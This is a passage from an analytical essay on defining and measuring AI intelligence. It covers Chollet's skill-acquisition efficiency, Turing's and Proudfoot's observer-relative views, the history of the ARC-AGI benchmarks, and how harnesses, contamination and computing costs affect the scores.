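| An impossibly large table with good actions for a vast range of environments | Very high | About zero, for the same reason |
| Deep Blue | Very low | About zero, because engineers supplied its skill at chess |
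| A system that learns many new games from a few attempts at each | High | High |

The measures give different results only for the impossibly large table. Any system that someone could build will face tasks its developers did not foresee, and a record of learning quickly is better evidence of how it will perform on those tasks than a record of skill.

Chollet uses the same idea to defend people who thought less of chess programs after the programs won. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using an ability they could also have used to learn many other things. We can't assume this about a machine. He thinks people who complain about an "AI effect" confuse the intelligence of the researchers with the program they made.

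Chollet's definition depends on how a system got a skill as well as on the mechanism it now has, so it can give identical systems different scores. If a translation program learned French from a few books and someone then copied the finished program, the two would translate every sentence alike and learn Italian equally fast, but French would count only towards the original's score. This seems wrong as an account of what intelligence is. The history is still good evidence about both programs, because if the original learned French quickly, we can expect the copy to learn Italian quickly too. Chollet says he is offering a definition that is useful for research, not the one true definition.

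The formula also doesn't penalize computation. Chollet notes that others might add penalties for computation, time, energy and risk. Without them, a program that tried billions of possible rules for each task could score very well if it needed few examples and little built-in knowledge.

### Turing's observer

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Alan Turing held that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. When we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person might therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, would not.

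In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020) bases her interpretation of Turing's test on his description of intelligence as an "emotional concept". She compares such concepts to colour. On one theory of colour, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. On her reading of Turing, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted conversation test. She also requires this to happen in the actual world, which excludes lookup tables too large to exist.

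Other readers take the 1948 passage as a warning about prejudice, not an account of what intelligence is. Proudfoot's interpretation, however, explains why the test measures whether a judge is fooled. A researcher interested only in the machine's behaviour could have given it problems to solve instead.

The obvious objection is that learning about a thing does not change it, so a machine does not become less intelligent when someone publishes its rules. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing said that once one can see cause and effect working in a brain, one regards it as "unimaginative donkey-work" instead of thinking. This plausibly describes how people react, but fully explaining a patient's brain would not make the patient less intelligent.

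Proudfoot's version avoids the simplest form of the objection because its standard is an average interrogator. One engineer who reads the program does not change the verdict, any more than one person in tinted glasses changes the colour of a tomato. In *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014), she also points out that Turing gave weight to the machine's own properties, so intelligence does not depend only on the observer.

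But average interrogators change over time. Many people now know how chatbots behave, so a program that would have fooled most interrogators in 1990 might fool few today. Either the program has become less intelligent without changing, or we have to choose one generation of interrogators as the standard. Colour doesn't have this problem, because learning about light doesn't change how red a tomato looks.

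If the average interrogator is the standard, the engineer's lower opinion is also no more accurate than the interrogator's, because the engineer is judging under abnormal conditions. So under the reading that gives observers the largest role, knowing a system's method cannot justify revising a judgment of its intelligence.

Turing described "a little experiment" to go with his claim. A poor chess player plays against either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out moves by following written rules. Turing said he had done something like this, and that the player may find it hard to tell which opponent he has. The experiment tests whether people can recognise a machine, not whether learning its rules lowers their opinion of it. To test the effect of learning the rules, one could have two groups play the same machine, explain its rules to only one group, and ask both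 to rate its intelligence and predict how it would do at another game. If the informed group gave lower ratings but no better predictions, the explanation would have changed only their feelings about the machine.

### Puzzles meant to resist brute force

Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It consists of coloured-grid puzzles of the kind that Beger, Mitchell and colleagues used. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret, so neither memory nor practice should help much. Two people who tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

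The test turned out to be vulnerable to brute force. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. The program took simple operations that people had written in advance and searched for a combination that worked on the examples. With 100 such operations there are 100 million four-step combinations, which a computer can search quickly. Similar programs dominated for the next three years.

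In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, combined this approach with a language model. He had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved about half the puzzles in a public set. It involved a lot of trial and error, but 8,000 is a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so GPT-4o's candidates were far better than a blind search would have produced.

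OpenAI's o3 did much better that December. Chollet announced that it scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took 172 times as much computing. The smaller run cost roughly $20 a puzzle, so the larger one would have cost thousands at the same rate. The larger run, which critics could fairly call brute force, added only about 12 points, so most of o3's score didn't depend on the extra attempts.

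A harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, gave better evidence of the extent of that ability. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored only 3% on it in May 2025. Anyone who had treated the ARC-AGI-1 score as proof of a general ability to find new rules would have expected a much higher score. By November 2026, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

ARC Prize, which runs the competitions, has also examined why particular systems succeed. In August 2025 it tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million parameters, whose designers had emphasised its brain-inspired structure of fast and slow parts. ARC Prize confirmed a score of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but found that replacing this structure with an ordinary network of similar size lowered the score only slightly. Much more of the score came from having the model revise its answer repeatedly and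 from training it on the worked examples of the puzzles it would be tested on. The score was still impressive for such a small model, but these findings left little reason to expect the brain-inspired structure to help on other tasks.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller network, CompressARC, with 76,000 adjustable numbers. It starts each puzzle from random settings and learns from that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 set, about the same share as the brute-force winner of 2020 solved on a different set. It uses information very efficiently, since it starts with no knowledge except what its designers built into its structure and has almost no experience of the puzzle. But it can do only these puzzles, and high efficiency on one family of tasks is no more evidence of breadth than high skill is.

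The main finding of the 2025 competition was the value of "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and improves it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, sums this up as "refinement is intelligence". Tao's two mathematicians also work this way, using each failure to revise their next idea. A loop can also be an expensive way to raise accuracy. When the company Poetiq added one to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

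By then Chollet's other worry, unlimited data, had become serious too. While solving an ARC puzzle, a Gemini 3 model correctly matched numbers to the colours ARC uses, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. The secret puzzles would still be new to the model, but not very different from ones it had practised. Chollet's formula would count that practice as experience and lower the score, but the leaderboard could not adjust for it because only the developers knew how much practice there had been.

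### Games scored by the number of moves

ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions. It must find out how the game works and how to win. The Foundation deliberately made the secret games different from the public ones, so that practice on the public games should help less.

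The scoring is meant to penalise brute force. For each level, the Foundation divides the number of actions a capable human needed by the number the system used, and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the system took 20, the system scores 25%. The Foundation stops a system after about five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more, because a player can sometimes win the first by luck.

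An earlier preview shows why this mattered. Its organisers ranked entries by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a program could take up to 96,000 steps in one game. The winner trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and the runner-up built a map of the states it had reached. According to the Foundation, both explored as much as they could to try to find a winning combination by chance.

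The new scoring penalises only the trials a system makes in the game, not its internal reasoning. A system could therefore work out the rules from a few moves, search through a million possible continuations in its own model of the game, and still get full marks. This search would be much like AlphaGo's, except that the system has to discover the rules first. The test therefore measures how well a system chooses its experiments, but not how much it computes between them.

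When the Foundation reports that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median performance among those who finished it, so a score of 100% matches people who succeeded and is higher than an average person would get.

When the test came out, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so which model looks better depends on the setup.

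In March the Foundation had argued that models could reason well only in areas where they had plenty of knowledge and a way to check their answers. The games avoid language and cultural knowledge, and players aren't told the goal. Scores of 70% and 79% are therefore strong evidence against that view, unless the developers had trained their models on many similar games, which the scores alone can't rule out.

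### What the harness gap shows

A harness is the software, tools and instructions around a model when someone uses or tests it. The standard setup has very little harness. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to reply, and the setup carries each reply forward to the next turn.

The Foundation excludes harnesses from its official scores because people can build their own solutions into them. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The harness works like Book A in Levesque's Summation Room, supplying answers that someone else worked out.

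Most harnesses are less blatant. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model write small programs to search its record of earlier moves. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The Foundation had the researchers develop harnesses on three public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. The results were similarly split between great success and complete failure.

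The first result shows that Opus could read the screen and choose good actions, since the harness did not do these things for it. So its score of zero without a harness was a poor guide to what it could do with help. The second result shows that the harness did not help everywhere. A harness may supply a strategy that the model lacks, or it may remove an obstacle to using abilities the model already has. The Duke harness may have done some of both.

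To tell whether a harness only removes an obstacle, such as poor record-keeping, or contains a strategy for certain games, researchers can run it unchanged on tasks its designers did not have in mind. A harness that only improves record-keeping should help wherever records matter, while the benefit of a game strategy should disappear outside those games.

The 30-point gap for Astra is harder to interpret than the gap for Opus because the adapted setup was designed, as far as its description shows, for a family of models rather than a particular game. If the setup mainly let Astra keep track of earlier turns in the way OpenAI had trained it to, 100% is the better estimate of Astra's competence, and the standard setup put it at a disadvantage. If the adapted setup included advice on how to explore unfamiliar games, part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the advice. Even then, the adapted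 setup could not explain most of Astra's success, because Astra scored 70.3% without it.

The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. Asking a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and developers later trained models to do it without being asked. The Foundation expects the best harness ideas to become part of models too. It also admits that a company may already run tools behind its model's interface, where outside testers can't see them. A user who will always have the harness can reasonably judge the model and harness together, but someone who wants to predict how the model will do on a task for which nobody has written a harness should give more weight to the standard score.

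### When computation is cheap

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) applies the idea of efficiency to research by giving models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in programming skill should not affect the result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts, meaning it needed about 43% as much experimental computing for comparable progress. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

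This is good evidence against the idea that AI does research only by trying everything. A system that used brute force would spend more on experiments than the experts did, not less. However, all the problems were in AI research, which the system's developers know well and have strong reasons to train it on.

One objection is that efficiency should not matter. If computing is cheap, a result that took a million attempts is as useful as one that took ten, and a proof is valid however wasteful the search for it was. Dismissing a system in 2024 because it cost too much per puzzle meant judging it partly by the price of chips. Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computation are the most effective in the long run, also supports the objection.

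This objection holds for tasks where attempts take little effort and a checker can recognise success. It is weaker where the work grows exponentially, which is the problem at the centre of Block's dispute with Dennett. If each further step in a plan multiplies the possibilities by ten, a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. o3 needed 172 times the computing for 12 more points, and Poetiq's loop cost 38 times as much for 23 more points. As in the search for proofs, better judgment about what to try can help more than extra computing or money.

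Cheap computing also does not make real-world trials quick or easy. A doctor cannot give a patient a thousand treatments to see which one works, and a new drug takes months to test however quickly a computer designed it. For such work, the number of real-world attempts a system needs is part of the result, and ARC-AGI-3 is right to count it. The amount a system computes between attempts matters much less, apart from its cost.
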